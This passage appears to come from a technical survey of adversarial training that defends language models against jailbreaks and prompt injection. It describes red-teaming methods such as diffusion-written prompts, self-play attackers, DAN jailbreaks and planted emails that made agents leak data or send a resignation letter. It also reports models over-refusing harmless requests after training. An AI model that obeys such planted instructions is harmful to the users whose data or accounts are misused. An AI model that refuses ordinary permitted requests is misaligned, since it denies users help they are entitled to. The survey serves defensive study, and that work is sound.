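The savings were smallest on the largest model, which is discouraging for a method meant to make adversarial training practical at scale. On Qwen, random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time after training with the reduced method, compared with 6% after full LAT. Peak memory fell by more than half on every model, which may be the more useful saving for anyone with limited hardware.

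He et al. tested only classifiers, which have a fixed set of labels and cannot over-refuse, and left chat models to future work. If the one-step attack that Xhonneux et al. tried on Gemma also works on larger models and against reworded requests, it would save more computation for chat models, because it removes nine tenths of the search.

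## Adversarial training with varied natural-language attacks

Training on rewordings protects a model only against the kinds its designers thought to include. MixAT, for example, uses a fixed list of 40 persuasion strategies. Two newer approaches don't need such a list. One samples prompts from a generative model of text, and the other trains a second language model to write attacks. Both target attacks that read like ordinary requests, which embedding attacks often miss.

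### Sampling prompts that fit a harmful answer

Hu and colleagues developed distributional adversarial training (DAT) to reduce both of the errors they describe, poor coverage of natural prompts and poor search around each one. Let q̃(x, y) be the natural distribution of prompts x and answers y, restricted to harmful answers, and let ℓ(x, y; θ) be the loss under the worst embedding attack on x. The defender would like to minimise the population risk,

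$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\,[\,\ell(x,y;\theta)\,]$$

In practice, adversarial training minimises the average of ℓ over a fixed dataset, which leaves out many natural prompts.

Sampling from q̃ takes two steps: draw a harmful answer, then draw a prompt that would naturally come before it. The second step is awkward for an ordinary language model, which predicts text from left to right and so produces answers from prompts. A diffusion language model instead fills in masked tokens anywhere in a text. If the answer is fixed and the prompt masked, the model writes a prompt to fit the answer, a technique known as inpainting. Hu and colleagues use it as follows:

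1. Take 100 harmful requests from HarmBench's training set, each with a harmful answer that begins by agreeing.
2. Use LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, to write 1,000 prompts for each answer.
3. Try every prompt on the model that is to be trained, have a judge score the replies, and keep the 16 prompts per request that draw the most harmful ones.
4. Run CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts, with a KL penalty on ordinary requests.

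The embedding attack in the last step has no effective limit on its radius. Only the number of gradient steps, 20 for Llama3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B, limits its strength.

### What the theorem guarantees

If R_diff is the same risk with prompts drawn from the diffusion model, Hu and colleagues prove that

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that the loss always lies between −M and M, and that the generated prompts resemble natural ones, with an average total variation distance of at most ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The proof uses the fact that the average losses under two distributions can differ by at most 2M times the total variation distance between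 them. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, for example, the two risks differ by at most 1.

Two averages of numbers between −M and M can't differ by more than 2M, so the bound is informative only if ε is well below 1. Hu and colleagues assume a value for ε rather than measuring it. The log-probabilities in the loss also have no natural limit M. Clipping the loss would provide one, but Hu and colleagues dropped even CAT's usual cut-offs in their experiments.

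The filter in step 3 also weakens the bound. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts restricts training to a region with a probability of about 0.016 under the diffusion model, so the distance between the prompts used and the prompts sampled is about 0.984. Even with a perfect generator, the bound for the filtered prompts would be 1.97M, barely below the trivial 2M, so the case for DAT depends on its experimental results.

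### How DAT compares with earlier methods

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used three attacks that rely on many attempts. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words, odd capitals and altered characters. The direct attack samples 1,000 answers to the plain request. The inpainting attack tries 1,024 prompts written by a diffusion model. An attack succeeds if any attempt draws an answer that the judge scores above 0.5 for harmfulness.

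The comparison includes CAT, LAT, circuit breakers (which redirect the hidden states behind harmful answers), and the version of MixAT that also trains on GCG suffixes. The last column shows how often each model complied with harmless requests in XSTest.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 0.66 |
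| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.46 |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 0.44 |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 0.67 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 0.54 |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 0.75 |
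| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 0.54 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0.39 |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 0.46 |

For 36% of requests, at least one attack succeeded against Llama3-8B after DAT, less than half the share for the next best method. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share was 18%. DAT made Llama about as prone to over-refusal as CAT did. Circuit breakers kept compliance high, but their training data included XSTest. The original Llama3-8B did far better on XSTest in Dékány and colleagues' tests, so the scores here can be compared only with one another. General knowledge scores hardly changed on Llama and fell slightly on Qwen, from 78.9% to 77.3%.

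DAT's advantage comes entirely from the inpainting attack. On Llama, the other four attacks together could have broken at most 10% of requests after MixAT, 17% after CAT and 18% after DAT. Hu and colleagues also used inpainting to make DAT's training prompts, so the model had already trained on prompts in this style, though not on the test requests. A low success rate for inpainting is therefore much less surprising for DAT than it would be for CAT or MixAT.

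In DAT's favour, diffusion prompts transfer well between models and are more varied than GCG or Best-of-N prompts, with an average similarity of 0.178 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Results on PAIR provide some independent evidence, since PAIR attacks succeeded less often after DAT than after CAT on both models, although MixAT did about as well. A stronger test would use natural attacks from another source. Past-tense and translated requests motivated the method, but Hu and colleagues do not list either among their attacks. They also searched for attacks on each request separately and did not test one string on many requests.

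### Which parts of DAT matter

Training on diffusion prompts without embedding attacks lowered the inpainting attack's success rate to 23%, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests. CAT, which trains only on embedding attacks, resists Best-of-N better but is more vulnerable to inpainting. The two halves of DAT therefore defend against different attacks, which supports the idea of two separate errors.

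In a smaller experiment, raising the number of prompts per request from 1 to 16 also cut the inpainting attack's success rate on Llama from 54% to 22%. The main results show a higher rate, 32%, for DAT with 16 prompts. The models in the smaller experiment scored only about 0.4 on XSTest, so they may simply have refused more readily.

The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, the inpainting attack succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt. They conclude that training needs prompts that naturally lead to harmful answers. But the original model already responds safely to the ineffective prompts, so training on them has little to correct. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of natural prompts from the benefit of effective ones.

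### One model as attacker and defender

DAT generates its prompts once, before training starts. A language model trained to attack can keep adapting instead. Reinforcement learning suits this because it needs only a score for each attempt: the program samples attacks, scores the results and makes the successful attacks more likely. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one set of weights for both sides in a method called Self-RedTeam. Each round of the game goes as follows:

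1. Draw a request. Half are harmful, and the other half are harmless but resemble harmful ones.
2. As attacker, the model rewrites the request, either to disguise a harmful aim or to make a harmless request look suspicious.
3. As defender, the model answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A judge model labels the request as harmful or harmless, and the answer as harmful or harmless and as a refusal or not. The defender earns points for a harmless answer, and for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the opposite score.

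The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of this game, in which each answer receives a reward between −1 and 1 and a plain refusal receives 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender could always refuse, so its equilibrium reward v is at least 0. If any prompt led to a reward below v, the attacker would switch to it, and the game would not be at equilibrium. The defender therefore receives at least v on every possible prompt, which means that the reward model rates its answer as safe.

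In principle, this covers every suffix and every universal attack, but only if the attacker can find any harmful prompt and training reaches an equilibrium. In practice, an attacker model writes mostly fluent text, and training may not reach an equilibrium. "Safe" also means only what the reward model rates as safe.

On Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam lowered PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. It helped much less against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns and whose success rate fell from 76% to 66%. The model answered as many harmless XSTest requests as before. When Liu and colleagues tested LAT on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Hu and colleagues measured a far smaller drop for LAT on Llama3-8B, so the effect probably depends heavily on the model and settings.

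Training on the game alone lowered the 14B model's win rate against GPT-4o in ordinary conversation from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary training on the original model's answers restored the win rate to 38.1%, but made the model less robust. The attack success rate on adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, a large collection of disguised harmful prompts, rose from 27.2% to 37.2%.

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks, using the same extra training for both. WildJailbreak requests succeeded 50.5% of the time after training on fixed attacks, 13 percentage points more than after self-play. The two methods performed equally on DAN, a set of handwritten jailbreaks named after the phrase "do anything now". The defender's progress also kept the attacks varied. When the attacker trained against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its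 attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

### Separate attackers and defenders

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both sharing weights between the attacker and defender and giving them opposite scores. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe. They also argue that if the attacker wins whenever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer.

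AdvGame uses two models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker earns a reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so it gains nothing by writing gibberish. A judge compares two answers and picks the better one, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them.

The first three attacks below were run directly against each trained model. DAN is a fixed set of prompts.

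| Model and training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 49.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 32.3% |
| AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 42.0% |

AdvGame protects much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP, whose fluent rewrites resemble the attacks AdvGame trains on. It does no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which still succeeds about a quarter of the time. Paulus and colleagues leave unreadable suffixes to perplexity filters, but Boreiko and colleagues found suffix attacks that mostly get past such a filter.

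The DAN results are directly relevant to universal attacks because the same handwritten text can introduce many different requests. AdvGame made these prompts much less successful on Qwen but only slightly less on Llama. After training, Llama also answered fewer of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in WildJailbreak (69.9%, down from 98.8%), although its XSTest score rose slightly.

Paulus and colleagues also used Qwen to test which parts of AdvGame matter. When the attacker learned the required format but did not get better at attacking, the success rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6% for WildJailbreak prompts, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% for HarmBench's precomputed attacks. Other changes to the training had larger effects. The WildJailbreak rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time, and to 49.5% when the training text was generated with the newest weights instead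 of a running average of recent weights. An improving attacker helps, but much of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam may come from more stable training.

### Whether more varied attacks make a better defence

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, changed only the source of the training attacks. Their attacker model saw no example jailbreaks and had to discover its own through reinforcement learning. Its reward is the product

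$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}$$

where S is 0 for a refusal and otherwise measures how specific and convincing the answer is, and I measures how well the answer serves the original request. Suppose a rewrite gets a detailed answer (S = 0.9) to a different, harmless question (I = 0.1). Its reward is only 0.09. If the reward were the sum, this rewrite would score 1.0, the same as one with 0.5 on both measures, and the attacker could succeed by changing the subject.

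They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the successful rewrites and measured the harmfulness of its answers under five attacks not used in training. The average harm score fell by 43.2%. When they repeated the training with prompts from PAIR, the score fell by 28.6%, and most of the reduction was against PAIR itself. This is good evidence that the source of the training attacks matters, though it comes from a single model.

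Protection varied by attack. Harm scores under AutoDAN fell by 50.8% on one benchmark and 74.9% on the other, but scores under PAIR fell by only 28.3% and 19.9%. Translating requests into less common languages became slightly more effective as an attack on one benchmark. A fixed set of handwritten role-play jailbreaks, another kind of universal attack, still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

The model also became much less willing to discuss fiction. It answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test but only 44.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and 8% of those about harmless contexts such as games and stories. Its MT-Bench score for conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues point out that the attacker had relied on fictional framings, so the defender learned to refuse them. The harmless examples in its training were all ordinary instructions that didn't look suspicious.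 Self-RedTeam and AdvGame include harmless requests rewritten to look harmful, and they kept XSTest compliance far higher. The exception was a Llama model that Paulus and colleagues trained with Self-RedTeam, which answered 75.6%.

### Keeping the attacker varied

An attacker that adapts can still settle on a few successful tricks, and a defender can forget how to resist attacks it no longer meets. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, try to prevent both. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, and give the attacker a bonus for filling neglected cells:

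$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{H(p_{A\cup\{x\}})-H(p_A)}{\max_b\,[H(p_{A\cup\{x_b\}})-H(p_A)]}\right)$$

Here A is the archive of successful attacks, p_A is the share of them in each cell, and H is the entropy, which is highest when the attacks are spread evenly across cells. The denominator is the largest increase in entropy that one attack in any cell b could produce. An attack in the emptiest cell therefore earns a bonus of about 1, and one that makes the spread less even earns no bonus. Failed attacks get half the bonus.

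To prevent forgetting, the defender also trains on old attacks from the archive. If an attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated threat is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

An attack with one success and no failures has the same estimated threat, 0.67, as one with seven successes and three failures, but the first estimate is much less certain. To pick attacks, the program draws a random value for each one from its range of plausible threats, so uncertain attacks sometimes get another trial. Each round, it also reduces the success and failure counts by a tenth, because old results are less informative about a defender that has since changed.

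Yu and colleagues compared DACE with MAGIC, an earlier method that also trains a separate attacker and defender in turn. Between steps 150 and 300, the average success rate of MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not trained against fell from 43.9% to 14.3%, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. The rate for DACE's attacker rose from 63.5% to 67.7%. DACE also produced the more robust defender:

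| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, original | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.6% | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| PAIR | 37.2% | 20.9% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 45.9% | 24.7% | 10.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.7% | 26.6% | 22.8% |

AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of attack strategies, remained the strongest attack, still succeeding 42.8% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B after DACE. The GCG figures look far better than AdvGame's, but this was probably a weaker version of the attack, since it succeeded only half as often on the original Llama model as in the tests by Paulus and colleagues. Yu and colleagues took the MAGIC results from that method's own paper rather than rerunning it.

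DACE lowered the success rate of handwritten DAN jailbreaks on Llama from 51.7% to 2.0%, while XSTest compliance barely changed. But DAN prompts are public and were not adapted to the trained model. The tests of Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, CHASE and DACE don't include a new search for one string that works on many requests, so they give little information about unseen universal attacks.

Every attack in the grid is also a single message. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort jailbreaks into seven types, one of which steers the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. X-Teaming, an attack of this type, succeeded on 94.9% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B before DACE and 79.1% after, so training on varied single messages carries over only a little to conversations.

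*DARWIN* (2026) raises a more practical objection to retraining both models. Repeatedly training the attacker takes a lot of compute and may make it forget strategies that used to work. Retraining the defender can make it less useful, and the benefit doesn't carry over to other models. *DARWIN* instead keeps an explicit pool of attack strategies, adding new ones and removing duplicates without training the attacker.

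### Adversarial training of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used similar training to defend Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection. In the paper's main scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has planted instructions to send the user's private data elsewhere.

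The attacker can't see the conversation in advance, so the planted text has to work across many conversations. Shi and colleagues therefore define the best attack as

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A(M(u,d,\delta),\,d)\big]$$

where u is the user's request, d the private data and M the model's output. A is 1 if the model makes the call that sends the data to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The average over conversations makes this a universal attack by definition. In practice, each search optimises the planted text on one set of invented conversations, and Google tests it on another.

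The training targets had to be useful answers instead of refusals. Google built the examples in three steps:

1. Generate varied conversations with different tools and different kinds of private data.
2. Find planted texts that succeed, using three automated searches, then have a language model expand them into thousands of variants.
3. Run the model on these conversations with an added warning not to reveal private information. Keep the answers that ignore the planted text and complete the user's task.

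The model then learns to give those answers without the warning. Google combined this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

Google tested the finished model by running new attack searches against it. It used TAP, actor-critic (in which one model proposes texts and another suggests improvements), and beam search (which adds random tokens). The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives success rates for stealing a passport number.

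| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average drop was 47 percentage points. Training stopped nearly all attacks with random tokens, even for the tool it had not covered, but a fluent universal attack still succeeded on the calendar tool almost every time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, since Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. Shi and colleagues suggest that its greater ability may have made fluent attacks harder to resist, because models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

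Testing Gemini 2.5 only on old attacks would have made it look much more robust. When Google reused 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. None of the tools in these prompts had appeared in Gemini 2.5's training data. Gemini 2.5 was therefore fairly robust to earlier attacks, even with unfamiliar tools, but not to attacks designed for it.

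Adding the warning to the trained model's prompt lowered TAP's success rate on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, the warning alone had lowered it to 10.8%. This short instruction was far more effective against the attack than adversarial training, but it could interfere when a user wants the assistant to share private information.

### Adversarial training of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI uses an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to protect the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click, type and read web pages for a user. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker can test a planted text in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to improve the text over several attempts. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers,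 who don't see the agent's reasoning.

In one attack found this way, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against such attacks, prioritizing those that currently succeed. By December 2025 it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users, with stronger safeguards outside the model.

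OpenAI does not report attack success rates from before or after the training, or results for universal attacks that its own attacker had not found. Its account therefore shows that a major product uses adversarial training, but not how much protection the training provides. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

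## How much robustness is gained and how it fails

Researchers who train a language model adversarially usually report a low attack success rate. That rate depends on the model, but also on how hard the testers searched for attacks, how many answers they sampled and which program scored them. Some defences with reported rates near zero failed almost every time against attacks designed for them.

### What a robustness claim has to state

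For a set X of harmful requests, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\max_{a\in A}\;\max_{j\le k}\;J(x,y_j),\qquad y_j\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid a_b(x))$$

Here A is the set of attacks, and a_b(x) is the prompt that attack a finds for request x with budget b. The model gives k answers to that prompt, y₁ to y_k, and the judge J returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. A request counts as broken if any answer to any attack's prompt is harmful.

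A model's score can change with the tester's choice of requests, attacks, budget, number of answers or judge. In a test of universal attacks, the attacker must fix the attack string before seeing the test requests. Otherwise, a high attack success rate may only mean that the search fitted the string to those requests.

Robustness evaluations should report both the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 measured attacks by success rate alone.

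Suppose that testers try three attacks on 100 requests, and each attack breaks ten. The share of requests broken by at least one attack depends on how much the attacks overlap:

| Overlap | Requests broken by at least one attack |
|---|---|
| All three break the same ten requests | 10% |
| The attacks succeed independently of one another | 27% |
| No request falls to more than one attack | 30% |

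The average success rate is 10% in every row, but an attacker can try all three attacks, so the combined figure is a better measure of the risk. Adding an attack can raise the combined figure but never lower it. A model tested against six attacks may therefore look worse than an equally robust model tested against three.

The number of answers sampled matters in the same way. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 1% of the time, one sample will usually miss it, but 100 samples will include at least one harmful answer 63% of the time. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) calls the average judge score over several answers jailbreak strength and the highest score jailbreak success. If one answer in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0, the strength is 0.1 and the success is 1. The highest score suits an attacker who can ask repeatedly and recognise a useful answer,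 while the average is more informative for a prompt injection that gets only one chance with each victim.

Relative figures can also mislead. Xu and colleagues define a defence's success rate as the fraction by which it reduces an attack's success. A defence that lowers the attack success rate from 90% to 9% scores the same as one that lowers it from 10% to 1%, although attacks still succeed nine times as often against the first.

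The budget is harder to state, because attacks use different mixtures of computation, queries and human effort. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes a benchmark run by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures it in dollars. One measure is the money spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. If a search spends $1,000 and finds 100 jailbreaks, the average cost is $10. But an attacker needs only one, and if all 100 are small variants of the same prompt, finding the first may take most of the $1,000. The benchmark therefore also estimates what an attacker would have to pay for a single universal jailbreak.

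### Errors of the judge

If a judge wrongly flags a share f of the harmless answers and misses a share m of the harmful ones, a true success rate s appears as

$$s(1-m)+(1-s)f$$

In the FAR.AI benchmark, people checked the judge's verdicts on answers from three models:

| Model | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | no harmful answers in the sample |
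| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | no harmful answers in the sample |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 | 21 of 85 |

With the error rates for Gemini, a true success rate of 50% would appear as 40%, and a true rate of 2% would appear as 6%. The judge would therefore understate the difference between weak and strong models. For the other two models, the share of harmful answers the judge would miss is unknown, because the sample contained none.

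Scoring errors can also make two similarly robust models look very different. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, scored seven small open models in two ways. A program counted an attack as successful unless the answer was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals. By this measure, attacks succeeded on 16.8% of prompts for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model that judged the content of the answers gave nearly equal rates, 17.2% and 18.4%.

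Much of the difference came from punctuation. The list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, but Llama-3.1 often wrote "can't" with a curly one, so it missed some refusals. At least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama-3.1 were refusals, and without them the attack success rate would have been about 21%. The content judge may also be wrong, since Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated either judge against human labels.

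Language-model judges usually agree well with people on ordinary test answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks four widely used judges against human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave under five attacks. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier from HarmBench, which Xhonneux and colleagues used to test CAT, was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model.

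Changing the score at which a judge calls an answer harmful did not solve the problem. A useful judge should at least give harmful answers higher scores than harmless ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge ranked a random harmful answer above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Averaging several judges did not help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

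These figures describe hard cases. Another automatic judge had already flagged every answer in the study as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to classify. Accuracy on all answers would be much higher, but mistakes among flagged answers matter most because an attack success rate counts those answers. The study also doesn't measure how many harmful answers the first judge missed, since it includes only answers that judge flagged.

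False alarms especially inflate the measured success rates of attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 87% of the time. Best-of-N, which scrambles a request and tries again, made up to 10,000 attempts per request in the study. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks by the judge's scores, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful.

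A better practice is to collect several flagged answers before counting a request as broken. If only 30% of flagged answers are harmful, one flagged answer is weak evidence, but the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 97%. This again assumes independent errors, which is optimistic when all ten answers respond to the same request.

None of the models in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had adversarial training, so judges may do better or worse on models that did. Circuit breakers, for example, can make a model write meaningless text in reply to a harmful request, which may be harder to judge than a refusal. Rando and colleagues also point out that a defence with an output filter similar to the judge can get an almost perfect score without blocking the harmful answers that the judge overlooks. The same could happen if a model is trained with a judge's verdict as its reward, as in Self-RedTeam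 and AdvGame, and then tested with a similar judge.

### Over-refusal and the missing chat template

R2D2 at first seemed to have become robust without losing much usefulness. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Xhonneux and colleagues measured a score of 61.7% for R2D2, compared with 60.3% for Zephyr, its counterpart without adversarial training. But the standard version of MMLU leaves out the chat template (the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply), which testers normally include when they attack a model.

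Without the template, the model continues text instead of answering a user, and it may not behave as it was safety-trained to. The usefulness and robustness scores then describe the model in two different modes, so no user gets both. Another common test, ARC, can't detect refusals because it only compares the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of answers.

When Xhonneux and colleagues put the template back, R2D2 answered only 42.5% of 40 simple harmless requests, such as a request for a story. It also refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. They ran the same tests on their own models, and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests reworded politely:

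| Model | Simple harmless requests answered | MMLU questions refused, of 5,700 | Polite harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 0 | 52.5% |
| Zephyr-7B with CAT | 99% | 217 | 0% |
| R2D2 | 42.5% | 308 | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0 | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 100% | 20 | 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 97.5% | 0 | 25% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 65% | 20 | 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 90% | 2 | 0% |

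CAT therefore also causes over-refusal, though much less than R2D2 in most of these tests. The Zephyr model trained with CAT answered nearly all the simple requests but refused 217 exam questions, an early sign of the over-refusal later found with XSTest.

R2D2's refusals depended partly on grammar. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands beginning with phrases such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that R2D2 refused a command to tell a story but agreed when asked politely, and that it also complied with some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. It had apparently learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing as well as their content. This helps explain its respectable score on MT-Bench, where the questions use the template but are worded differently.

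Politeness worked against R2D2 on only one harmful request in eight, so it was far from a general attack. The true rates in the last column may be higher because the automatic judge marked several harmful answers as safe.

Models trained with later methods such as MixAT and CHASE still refuse too many harmless requests, and their attack success rates are low partly because they refuse more readily. A fair comparison of two models' robustness would first adjust them to answer the same share of harmless requests, but published tests seldom do this.

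### Weak attacks and adaptive attacks

An attack success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, which may be much higher. The search may have stopped too early, used prompts designed for a different model, or optimised for a poor target, as GCG did on Llama-3 before researchers gave it the IRIS loss. Running the attack with a larger budget is one useful check. If the success rate is still rising when the search ends, the final figure reflects the budget more than the defence.

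R2D2 blocked nearly all GCG suffixes in its original tests, but Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion later broke it on all 50 requests they tried (*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, 2024). They designed a prompt for R2D2 with a structure unlike the suffix attacks in its training, and combined it with random search. Earlier attacks had reached a 61% success rate on a different set of requests.

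Judging errors are unlikely to explain this result. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest score for harmfulness. They also read the answers themselves and found many false positives only for Claude 2.1. They adapted the prompt to each model but not to each request, which made much of the attack universal.

Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same attack on three models trained with CAT or CAPO, and it never succeeded, although it worked on every request against the original Phi-3-Mini. That is encouraging, but they used the published prompt, which was adapted to R2D2, and did not redesign it for their own models. The inpainting attack of 2026 succeeded on about nine tenths of requests against two other models trained with CAT.

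In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew how each defence worked and had plenty of computation. For each defence, they chose the method most likely to work: gradient search, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, or human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they were not just exploiting the scoring.

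Three of the 12 defences rely on training the model:

| Defence | Purpose | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Resist jailbreaks | 100% success on HarmBench |
| StruQ | Resist prompt injection | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Resist prompt injection | 96% success, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks |

*Claudini* (2026) reports that attack algorithms that AI agents developed on other models succeeded 100% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best conventional method after tuning.

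Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with those of early image defences that trained on weak or precomputed attacks. In their view, only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. That criticism applies less to CAT, latent adversarial training, MixAT and the self-play methods, which search for attacks during training. Nasr and colleagues did not test any of these methods, and they have not been tested to this standard.

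People were still the best attackers. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, they collectively succeeded every time on a selected group of defences and tasks, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because hundreds of them together had many more ideas to try than one search. Even so, it exposes a weakness in adversarial training for text, which depends on automated searches that still miss attacks people find.

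### Why image scores are easier to compare

On images, gradient attacks such as PGD take little compute and are stronger than the attacks people devise. RobustBench tests every model with the same attacks under the same perturbation bound, and its scoring requires no judge. Replacing the standard attacks with a stronger one lowered the accuracy of the second-ranked CIFAR-10 model by about two percentage points, whereas a stronger attack on Meta SecAlign raised the attack success rate by 94 points.

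Nasr and colleagues recall that researchers regularly broke published image defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Robustness scores for images became reliable only after the field developed strong standard attacks, which was much easier because image perturbations had a fixed bound. Text has no natural bound, and its standard attacks are much weaker.

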